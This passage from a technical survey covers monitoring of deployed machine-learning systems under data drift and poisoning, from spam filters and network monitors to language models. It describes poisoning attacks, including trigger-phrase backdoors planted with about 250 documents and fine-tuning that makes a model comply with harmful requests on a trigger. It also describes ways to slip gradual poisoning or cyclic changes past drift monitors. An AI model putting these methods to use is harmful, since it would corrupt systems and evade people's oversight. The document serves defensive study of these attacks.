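| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Questions that become harder | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The extra predictions shortened the delay by 20% on the images and 12% on the questions. In the image test, a method that used no labels never raised an alarm. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. On the questions, the average time to an alarm was 450 steps with GPT-4.1 and 509 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

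The guarantee holds however the data change and however good the second model is, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the current ones. Hospitals often have labels mainly for patients whose doctors ordered a further test, and these patients may be unusually ill. The labels must also arrive on time. If the outcome is death within 14 days, the newest complete labels are for patients from two weeks ago, and a model that retrains weekly has been updated twice since then.

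The mathematics also treats the model as fixed. A hospital could restart the monitor after each update, but each restart would discard the accumulated evidence. Detection was delayed by 160 steps even in the image test, so if the model changed every 100 steps, the monitor might never raise an alarm.

### Reproducing the change in older data

New record software may change a hospital's data even when its patients have not changed. Finlayson and colleagues note that even routine updates can alter how the software defines a variable. Leest and colleagues' method suits such cases. It reproduces recorded faults in older labelled data.

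Leest and colleagues distinguish a person's true features X from the recorded features X*. A pipeline fault changes how people are recorded, P(X*|X), but not their true features. If a failed database match has left age missing from 60% of current records, the software removes age from 60% of earlier records and fills the gaps the same way the live pipeline does. It then weights the earlier records to match the current population, using only features the fault did not affect. Running the model on this altered data gives an estimate of its current performance.

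The researchers simulated missing values, delayed updates and inconsistent conversions in 15 real datasets. For missing values, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points across 12 of these datasets, compared with 3.4 when assuming no change. On data from a music service, the F1 estimate was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.2 when assuming no change. An error of 6.8 points is still too large for a gate with a tolerance of five points. On loan data, assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 estimate.

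In a simulated 12-week deployment at the music service, where labels became available only after 37 days, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the previous week, and performance fell even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but it may have violated one of the method's assumptions. Their weighting assumes that the relation between the unaffected features and everything else, including the outcome, stays the same, so the method would miss any decline caused by a change in that relation.

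The same simulation gave more encouraging results for repairs. In week 6, correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most. Fixing a failed database match would have helped little, even though the failure affected many records. A hospital could use such estimates to decide which fault to fix first, if its systems record the faults.

### When treatment changes the label

All these methods treat the eventual outcome as the correct answer. But doctors act on alerts, and a successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a mistake.

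Suppose 80% of flagged patients would develop sepsis without treatment. The alert prompts doctors to treat all of them early, and this prevents three quarters of the cases. If p is the share who would fall ill without treatment, u the share who receive it because of the alert, and e the share of cases it prevents, then:

share recorded as ill = p(1 − ue) = 0.8 × (1 − 1 × 0.75) = 0.2

The records now show the same 20% as Hospital B, where the model had failed. More labels don't help, because prevented cases would still count as errors. Prediction-powered monitoring would correct its estimates to match these labels and could raise an alarm about a model that was saving lives.

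Retraining can make this worse. Suppose the model flags patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, and each new version learns from the most recent outcomes:

| Version | Predicted risk for these patients | Alert and early treatment | Recorded as ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | Yes | 20% |
| First update | 20% | No | 80% |
| Second update | 80% | Yes | 20% |

The first update would pass an ordinary test before release. Its holdout set comes from the same records, in which 20% of these patients fell ill, so the update appears more accurate than the original. Once it is in use, the alerts stop and most of the patients develop sepsis.

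Real effects are probably much smaller. Doctors treat many patients without an alert, and Wong and colleagues note that research up to 2021 had not shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve outcomes. If treatment prompted by alerts prevented 5% of cases instead of 75%, the recorded share would be 76%, and retraining would hardly change the model.

Labels can also change when patients' health has not. Finlayson and colleagues report that US hospitals recorded more sepsis diagnoses when they were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death. They also describe radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms and became worse at detecting disease. If radiologists see a model's prediction before writing the report that supplies the label, the label can repeat the model's mistake, and a test against that label will count the mistake as correct.

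As a safeguard, a hospital can run a model silently at first, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest for new clinical settings. Nobody acts on the predictions, as in Uber's shadow testing, so they can't influence the outcomes. This also works for a new version, as long as the old version's alerts aren't already changing treatment. Once a model is in use, a hospital could withhold a small random share of its alerts and compare outcomes with and without them. That would provide labels unaffected by the alerts, but some patients would miss a warning they needed.

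## Spam filters and network monitors: training data supplied by attackers

Spam filters and network monitors learn from data that their opponents send. To learn what this month's spam looks like, a filter has to train on this month's spam, which spammers write. Developers of antivirus software have the same problem. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that they collect samples from repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. An attacker can therefore add to the training data by attacking a honeypot.

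Spam filters and network monitors also have to keep retraining, because spammers reword their messages to get past filters and normal network traffic varies with the time of day and the programs in use. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) complained that statistical filters, which were supposed to adapt by themselves, had led to "a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors".

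An outside attacker can usually add data but can't change or delete what is already there. Two groups of experiments in 2008 and 2009 tested how much harm an attacker can do this way.

### A spam filter and 1% of its training mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for instance every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write the text of messages but not their headers, and the filter learns every attack message as spam. These labels are correct, so a check for wrong labels would not detect the attack messages.

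SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of good mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Let s(w) be the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and h(w) the share of good messages that do. Leaving aside an adjustment for rare words, the score is:

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels messages that score up to 0.15 as good, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as unsure.

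The attacker sends messages full of words that people use in good mail. Once the filter has learned these messages as spam, the words score higher and the filter starts to reject good mail. The table uses invented word counts to show what happens when 101 such messages join 10,000 others, half of them spam:

| Word | Share of good mail | Share of spam, before and after | Score, before and after |
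|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1% | 0.1%, then 2.1% | 0.09, then 0.68 |
| Common | 60% | 20%, then 21.6% | 0.25, then 0.26 |

The rare word's score changes completely, while the common word's score barely changes because the filter has already seen it in thousands of messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) explains that any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in a new message, but the message will probably contain several rare words.

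In the experiment, the attack messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of online newsgroup posts. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate. Users who turn it off see all the spam, which is what the spammer wants.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were extremely long. At 2% of the training set, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, they would have made up about three quarters of the words in the training set. A simple limit on message length would have stopped them. Nelson and colleagues say that attackers could adapt to such a check, but did not test this.

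A focused attack needs far fewer words. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the rival's name and products. The researchers added 300 such messages to a training set of 5,000. Guessing 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, although there were only 20 targets. A test of overall accuracy would probably miss this attack, because most other mail would still arrive.

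Huang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, wrote in 2011 that the known attacks on deployed spam filters were mostly evasion. Spammers disguised suspicious words or added harmless ones to get messages past a model that was already trained. This is weak evidence that poisoning was rare, because the gradual decline in accuracy that poisoning can cause may look like ordinary drift.

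### A network monitor that learns to accept an attack

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a monitor for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It learns without labels. The monitor measures the traffic on each link of a network and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation, such as the daily rise and fall. It then splits each new measurement y into a part that fits these patterns and a remainder:

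y = y_normal + y_remainder

It raises an alarm if ‖y_remainder‖², the squared size of the remainder, exceeds a threshold.

PCA looks for the directions in which traffic varies most. An attacker can send uneven amounts of extra traffic along the route of a planned attack until PCA treats variation along that route as normal. When the attacker later floods the route, most of the flood fits the learned patterns and the remainder is small.

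The researchers used recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network. They trained the monitor on one week and then simulated an attack on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval of the following week. Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of the attacks. It missed 28% when the attacker had raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% during the training week. This attacker could see only the traffic at one entry point to the network.

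An attacker can also spread the poisoning over several weeks. The monitor retrains each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything it flagged. The attacker starts with a little extra traffic and sends more each week. Each new version of the monitor is trained on some of this traffic, so it accepts slightly more, which is then used to train the next version. Removing flagged traffic doesn't help much, because the monitor that decides what to remove is already poisoned. Google's comparison of successive batches has a similar weakness, since a fault that spreads slowly enough never triggers an alert, and an attacker can deliberately keep to that pace.

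*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported that a 5% increase in volume each week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of success. Growth of 1% or 2% a week takes many more weeks but is harder to notice.

The 2009 test of gradual poisoning used simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week. The real six-month record changed too much for the monitor to work consistently, even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that the monitor's failure in this easier setting is strong evidence against it, but the test can't show how poisoning and natural change would interact. Rubinstein and colleagues also say that learning from changing traffic is hard because a system can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. The data stream experiments below examine this problem.

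### How forgetting makes an attack cheaper

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a simpler detector, for which they could prove how much an attacker can achieve. It represents each web request as a point x and calculates the mean c of past points. It accepts a new point if it lies within a radius r of the mean:

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The detector then updates the mean with the accepted point. The fastest way for an attacker to get a malicious request outside the radius accepted is to send points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that request. Each point passes the check and moves the region slightly towards the malicious request.

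The number of points required depends on how much the detector remembers. If it keeps all n past points, the first attack point moves the mean by r/(n+1), the next by r/(n+2), and so on. After k points:

distance = r × [1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+k)] ≈ r ln((n+k)/n)

Now suppose the detector keeps only n points, and each new point replaces an old one chosen at random. Every attack point then moves the mean by r/n on average:

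distance = kr/n

For n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly this many points:

| Distance to move the mean | All past points kept | Window of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| 1r | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 |

When the detector keeps all its training data, each malicious example shifts it less than the last, so the number of examples an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move it. When the detector keeps only a window of recent data, the shifts stay the same size.

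Keeping every data point also slows legitimate learning. Suppose normal traffic shifts slightly and the detector accepts all the new points. If it keeps a window of 1,000 points and drops the oldest first, the window contains only new data after 1,000 requests. A detector that started with 1,000 points and keeps them all is only halfway to the new mean by then, and needs 9,000 requests to get 90% of the way. Forgetting old data therefore helps a continuously learning system adapt, but also makes it easier to poison.

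Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point most similar to the new one, hoping to preserve variety. The attacker's effort still grew only in proportion to the distance. In a test on real web requests with a window of 250, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the points before the detector accepted a malicious request.

One reason attackers need so few points is that real attacks may already be close to the accepted region. The 20 kinds of attack in the study lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside it. At 0.18r, keeping all the data makes little difference at first, as the table shows, but it makes more as the history grows. After a million requests, the same attack would take about 197,000 points against a detector that keeps all its data, but still only 180 against one that uses the window.

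### Limits per source

The attacker in these calculations supplies every new point. In practice legitimate requests arrive as well, and they pull the mean back. Let v be the attacker's share of the traffic, and d the distance the mean has moved so far. With a window, each attack point pushes the mean forward by r/n, and each legitimate point pulls it back by d/n on average. The two effects balance when:

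v r = (1 − v) d

d = r v/(1 − v)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the expected position of the mean by at most 0.053r, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 5r would take five sixths of the traffic. Keeping all past data gives a much weaker guarantee, because it only makes the attacker wait longer.

The 20 kinds of attack would need to make up between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to succeed. Kloft and Laskov simulated one that was predicted to need 15.2%, and it failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. A share of 15.2% means 179 attack requests for every 1,000 legitimate ones. An attacker could easily send that many to a small website, but would have to send almost 18 million a day to a site that receives 100 million legitimate requests a day.

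An operator can try to keep v low by limiting how much any one source contributes to training, for example 100 requests per internet address per day. This stops an attacker with one address but not one with a botnet. It also gives too little weight to an office where hundreds of people share an address. Limits per account have a similar weakness if accounts are free, because an attacker can open many of them. Huang and colleagues point out that many users of a webmail service may be malicious and mislabel mail on purpose. People can manipulate ratings of a chatbot in the same way.

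The guarantee also assumes that legitimate traffic doesn't drift and that the detector accepts all of it. As the mean moves, the detector may start to reject legitimate requests, which then no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a gate that returns the detector to a safe earlier state and pauses learning if the false alarm rate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most 0.058r.

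To measure false alarms, the operator needs a sample of traffic known to be legitimate. Natural changes in traffic can also raise the false alarm rate, so the gate may block learning just when the detector needs to adapt. An attacker who wants to keep the detector out of date could trigger the gate on purpose.

### Rejecting data that makes the model worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains the filter with and without a new message and compares the results on trusted mail. If the message makes the filter much worse, the defence leaves it out of the training set.

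In their test, the filter was trained on 20 messages, once with the new message added and once without it, and each time it classified 50 others. They repeated this five times with different samples and averaged the results. Each message from the dictionary attack caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more good messages on average, while an ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more errors. A threshold between these two figures caught every attack message without a false alarm.

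The test included only 120 ordinary spam messages, so the true false alarm rate could still have been as high as about 2.5%. At that rate, a filter that learned from 10,000 messages a day would wrongly discard 250 of them. The small training sets also made the attack easier to detect, because one message has much more effect in a training set of 20 than in one of 10,000.

The defence failed against the focused attack because that attack targets a future message, such as the rival's bid, and the trusted mail contains nothing like it. Any test on trusted data has the same weakness, since it can only reveal harm to the kinds of cases the data includes. Like an old holdout set, trusted mail also goes out of date, so the test may reject messages that the filter needs to learn from.

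The idea reached SpamBayes users on the filter's mailing list, where Justin Mason suggested building it in to stop the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he was probably doing something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds for good mail and spam after each round of training, since the attack raises the scores of both. With this change, the filter never classified good mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the training set.

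### Robust statistics

Another defence is to use statistics that a few extreme values can't change much. PCA is vulnerable because it relies on variance, which squares each value's distance from the mean. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced it with a method based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median:

MAD = median(|x_i − median(x)|)

For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the MAD is 1. If the last value changes to 1,000, the standard deviation rises to 442 and the MAD is still 1.

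ANTIDOTE combines this method with a more robust alarm threshold. Poisoning affected ANTIDOTE much less than it affected the original monitor, and ANTIDOTE rejected more of the poisoned training data. Without poisoning, it performed about as well as the original.

Robust statistics reduce an attacker's influence but don't remove it. An attacker who controls 10% of the values can still move the median to about the 56th percentile of the legitimate data, and one who controls more than half can put it anywhere. Robust statistics also don't distinguish malicious minorities from legitimate but unusual ones. If a new video service accounts for 10% of a network's traffic, a robust monitor will tend to give it little weight, as it would an attack of the same size. The monitor may keep raising false alarms about the service until the traffic becomes more common.

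### Records of where data came from

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, when it arrived and which versions of the model learned from it. If an operator discovers that someone has taken over an account, the operator can use the record to find everything the account supplied and return to a version of the model from before the attack.

But an accurate record can describe harmful data. In the attack on the network monitor, the extra traffic entered through the recorded entry point. A page from a respected website may contain text that an attacker added an hour earlier. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that language models learn from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. The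 paper's own experiments suggest that an attacker needs far less than that.

### 250 documents in a language model's training data

Language models learn from text collected across the web, so anyone who can publish a page may be able to supply training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they learn from more text. Souly and colleagues, from institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

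The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained a piece of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably worse.

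The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The 13-billion-parameter model learned from 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was:

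420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Adding this much text can't change any token's share of the data by more than 0.00016 percentage points. In the example from Google's system, an alert required a change of three percentage points, nearly 20,000 times as much. A threshold low enough to catch the added text would be impractical, because ordinary changes in what people write about are much larger. Averages, missing values and other statistics for the whole batch would also hardly change.

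Kloft and Laskov's detector learns only a mean, and every legitimate point pulls that mean back, so their result doesn't show that such a small share is harmless to a language model. A language model can learn a separate response to a rare phrase, and clean documents that don't contain the phrase probably do little to undo it. In related tests, models learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, but behaved normally without it and even with a similar phrase. A holdout set that doesn't contain the trigger would therefore miss the backdoor, as it would miss the focused attack on SpamBayes.

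Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The experiments do not show that an attacker could do this to a commercial model. The researchers placed the documents directly in the training data, bypassing the filters for low-quality text that might have caught the gibberish. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more documents. When they continued to train a model on clean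 data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. A continuously learning system might lose a backdoor in this way, but an attacker could keep supplying new poisoned documents.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later studies suggest that the required number isn't always constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. Its experiments measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text, a general harm that ordinary tests can detect more easily than a backdoor.

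*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a more realistic method, in which an attacker uses no trigger and posts in public online discussions to make a model favour one of two competing names. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without poisoning. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions removed more than half of this effect, and more than 85% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

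*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) describes attempts to make a model misbehave when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. When poisoned documents made up 0.01% of the training data or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all later training. With 0.1%, the success rate was 0.2% after the first stage of training, 22.5% after fine-tuning and 20% at the end. A test after the first stage would have found almost nothing, perhaps because a model at that stage can't yet do much as an agent. The runs were not repeated with different random starting points, so the exact rates are uncertain.

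Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to fine-tune models to answer Michael in German but respond normally to other prompts. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, never showed this combination after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone. In runs that mixed 1,500 poisoned examples with clean ones, the highest success rate was between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data eventually weakened the attack. An operator who suspects a dataset is poisoned therefore can't assume that adding clean data will make the model safer.

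## Data stream experiments: telling an attack from natural change

Spam filters and network monitors have to learn from changing data, but an attacker can cause such changes on purpose. Researchers have studied this problem with data streams, long sequences of examples that software processes as they arrive, often without storing them. Most stream experiments measure how quickly a system detects a change and adapts to it. A few test whether a system can adapt to natural changes while resisting attacks.

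### How a standard detector responds to errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, is one of the oldest and most popular detectors. It monitors how often a classifier is wrong. Let p be the error rate over the n labelled examples so far, and s its standard error:

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

DDM records p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) explain in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that after a warning, the system starts to save new examples and trains a second classifier on them in the background, and that after an alarm, the second classifier replaces the first.

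Suppose a classifier has misclassified 10% of 1,000 examples, and its error rate on new examples then jumps to 30%. DDM issues a warning after about 50 more examples and an alarm after about 105, so the new classifier starts with the roughly 55 examples saved between the two.

The jump may be natural, as when listeners start to skip Christmas songs in January. But an attacker could cause the same jump by supplying 22% of the new examples, all with labels that contradict the classifier's predictions. DDM receives only a record of right and wrong predictions, so it responds the same way to both. In an attack, about 12 of the 55 saved examples would be false, and the new classifier would learn from them.

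### Isolated false examples and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts individual examples, for instance by changing their labels. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a consistent, believable pattern, so a filter that removes isolated outliers will not catch them.

Both can interfere with a system that is adapting to a real change. Suppose a shop's fraud model flags orders above €100, and customers' habits change so that the right threshold is now €150:

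| False data | Effect on adaptation | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | €150 |
| Single examples that follow the old rule | Delayed | €120 |
| Single examples that go beyond the new rule | Exaggerated | €180 |
| A false concept that points the other way | Misdirected | €60 |
| A false concept that repeats the old rule | Cancelled | €100 |

A false concept can also do harm when nothing else is changing, by triggering an alarm that causes the system to replace a good classifier with a bad one. Korycki and Krawczyk write that isolated false examples will not cause such alarms, but the DDM example shows that a large enough burst can. Attacks can also waste experts' time if they label only the examples that look most informative, because a false concept will attract their attention by looking new.

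Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to become more and more common in the stream, while attacks make up a small share of the data and may come and go. This is a reasonable guess about many attackers, but an attack that gradually shifts a running mean looks more like natural drift. A natural change may also break the pattern by affecting only a small group of users.

### A detector that resists poisoned data

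Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress examples and then reconstruct them. If new data differ from what the network has learned, the reconstructions become less accurate. For an example with features x_i and label y, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the error is:

error = √[Σ(x_i − x̂_i)² + Σ(y_k − ŷ_k)²]

The hats mark the reconstructed values. The detector averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 examples and calculates its trend. It raises an alarm if the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one.

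The detector learns from the stream, so an attacker could poison it too. Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. One limits the influence of extreme examples during training, and the other switches off inputs that resemble noise. Neither uses information about who supplied the data.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples. Software generated six, and the others came from fields such as particle physics and network security. They found no real streams with known attacks of this kind, so they added their own attacks. In one experiment they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. In another they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each.

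The table gives average robustness scores across the 12 streams. The paper defines the score as the share of accuracy lost to an attack but treats higher values as better, so the figures appear to show the share kept.

| Detector | Changed labels | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| EDDM, a variant of DDM | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| WSTD, the best of five older detectors | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| New detector | 0.82 | 0.75 |

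The new detector scored highest on every stream. It still scored highest when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels, averaging 0.66 against false concepts, compared with 0.34 for WSTD. Limiting extreme examples helped more against changed labels, and switching off noisy inputs helped more against false concepts.

The false concepts did more damage with far fewer examples. Even 100 of them made up only 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of those in the shortest streams. With enough false concepts, classifiers that relied on the older detectors did worse than random guessing.

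These results show that the classifier stayed accurate, but they do not show that the detector could identify an attack. Korycki and Krawczyk did not report separate alarm rates for attacks and natural changes. A detector can do well on their test by giving little weight to any small group of unusual examples, whatever the cause. Changing labels at random is also a crude attack that does not imitate a natural change.

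### Drift that depends on the deployed model

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, studied attackers who send test inputs to a classifier, learn which ones it accepts and then send more like them. The resulting drift depends on the classifier, so the defender has some control over it.

In one example, two features are both 1 for legitimate users and both 0 for malicious ones. If the classifier uses both features, an attacker can discover this and set both to 1, making the attack look exactly like legitimate data. If the classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1,0) and (1,1), so the attacker cannot learn that the second feature matters. The defender can then train a hidden model on the second feature, which will reject (1,0) even though the classifier accepts it.

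The system ranks the features by importance and assigns them alternately to the two models. If the rate at which the models disagree moves more than three standard deviations from normal, people label 500 examples. The system retrains only if these labels confirm that accuracy has fallen.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets. Each stream had 20,000 examples, and the main attack began halfway through. The table gives the accuracy over the whole stream:

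| Dataset | No updates | Hidden model | Every example labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing and ordinary websites | 68.9% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

The hidden-model system needed labels for only 2.5% of the examples. An earlier detector by the same researchers, which counts cases the classifier is unsure about, missed all four attacks because the simulated attacker avoided such cases.

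The legitimate data in these streams never changed, so the experiment did not test whether the system could distinguish an attack from natural drift. A browser update that alters how computers record mouse movements might also make the two models disagree. The labels would show that accuracy had fallen, but not whether an attack had caused the drop. An attacker who copied a complete legitimate record could satisfy both models.

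In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues still described ordinary drift detectors as unable to distinguish one type of drift from another. They tried to identify drift from one cause, the model's own predictions. For example, recommending a song may lead people to play more songs like it. Their method regularly switches the predictions for different groups of cases, regardless of the correct answer, and checks whether the groups grow or shrink in response.

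This is an experiment on the system's users, so it can reveal causes that passive monitoring would miss. In simulations where predictions had no such effect, the method reported an effect in 0% to 20% of runs, even though its significance level was 1%. Some users must also receive arbitrary predictions, which might be acceptable for songs but not for sepsis alerts.

### When the data cannot reveal the cause

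There is a mathematical limit to what any test can do with the data alone. Let P_A be the distribution of the data that a test receives during an attack, and P_N the distribution during a natural change. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference in the probability of any event S:

TV(P_A, P_N) = max_S |P_A(S) − P_N(S)|

An alarm is one such event, so:

|P_A(alarm) − P_N(alarm)| ≤ TV(P_A, P_N)

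If a test raises an alarm for 5% of natural changes and the distance is 0.05, the test can detect at most 10% of attacks. The distance is measured over everything the test receives, so small differences between individual examples can add up over a large batch. But if an attacker imitates a natural change perfectly, the distance is zero and more data will not help. The two hospitals with identical data but different illness rates are an example of this limit.

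The limit also makes natural causes harder to identify. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that doctors prescribe mainly to severely ill patients. If the disease becomes more severe, the recorded link between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment works as well as before. If nobody records severity, the data alone cannot show that the treatment's effect is unchanged.

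Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, similarly argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a detector cannot determine which patterns in training data someone planted as hidden triggers. They added hats to some training images of cats, without changing the labels, and the model then tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. They also found that a tennis ball could act as a trigger in a model trained on unaltered images.

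Take again the song whose plays triple overnight because of either a film or a bot farm, and suppose the bots imitate listeners so well that the play records have the same distribution in both cases. A test on those records alone must then have the same alarm rate for both, but outside information can make it possible to tell them apart.

Suppose the service also checks the age of each account, and 80% of the extra plays come from accounts more than a year old if the film is responsible, but only 20% if bots are. The service picks three of the extra plays at random and raises an alarm if at least two come from newer accounts. The chance of an alarm is about 10% if the film is responsible and 90% if bots are.

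Timing can also help, since an increase that begins just after the film's release is more likely to be natural, although an attacker could wait for the release. Trusted labels are harder to imitate. If a panel of listeners whom the service knows to be real also starts to play the song more, bots cannot be the only cause. Any of these checks can stop working, because an attacker can buy old accounts or try to join the panel. Records of where data came from also help with accidents, such as the faulty file that Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook for an attack.

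### Real changes that detectors miss

An attacker may instead want to hide a change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows which changes escape detectors that compare two windows of data.

Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 examples with the 100 before them, in a stream that alternates between 50 examples of type A and 50 of type B. Any 100 consecutive examples include 50 of each type, so the two windows always have the same mix. The detector finds no drift, although the data change every 50 examples.

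The changes that escape depend on the reference data:

| Reference data | Changes that can escape |
|---|---|
| The window just before the current one | Cycles exactly as long as the window |
| A fixed window from the start | Such cycles, if their average matches the reference data |
| All earlier data | Changes during the initial period, if later data stay at that period's average |

These weaknesses come from the choice of windows, so they can't be fixed by a better measure of distance or more data within each window. Hinder and colleagues confirmed this with a standard two-sample test on artificial streams of 1,000 examples. The test missed a cycle of 100 examples when it used either a sliding window or a fixed reference window of 100, but detected it with a fixed reference window of 150 or one that kept growing.

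Using several detectors with different windows therefore makes such attacks harder. Detectors that look for any change within a single window do not have this weakness. Other detectors have different weaknesses. For example, a test that examines one feature at a time can miss a change in how two features are related.

To exploit these gaps, an attacker must know the window length and control the mix of data over time, which is much harder than adding a few false examples. Operators can also use the gaps to avoid false alarms. On data from a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged a leak. But a detector that ignores weekly cycles will also miss an attack that follows a weekly cycle.

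### What regularisation can and cannot prevent

Continual learning research covers models that learn a series of tasks, often without access to earlier data. A task can be a new set of categories or just a new batch of the same kind of data. Many methods use regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from the previous model.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed how well this protects against poisoning. In their simplest case, the model is a single number w that tries to match a true value. Each batch supplies an observation y_t, to which the attacker adds η_t:

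w_t = c·w_{t−1} + (1 − c)(y_t + η_t)

A higher c means stronger regularisation. Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 0, and the attacker adds 2 to every batch. Ignoring random noise, the model's value is:

| Batches | c = 0.9, no attack | c = 0.9, attack | c = 0.99, no attack | c = 0.99, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 11.9 |

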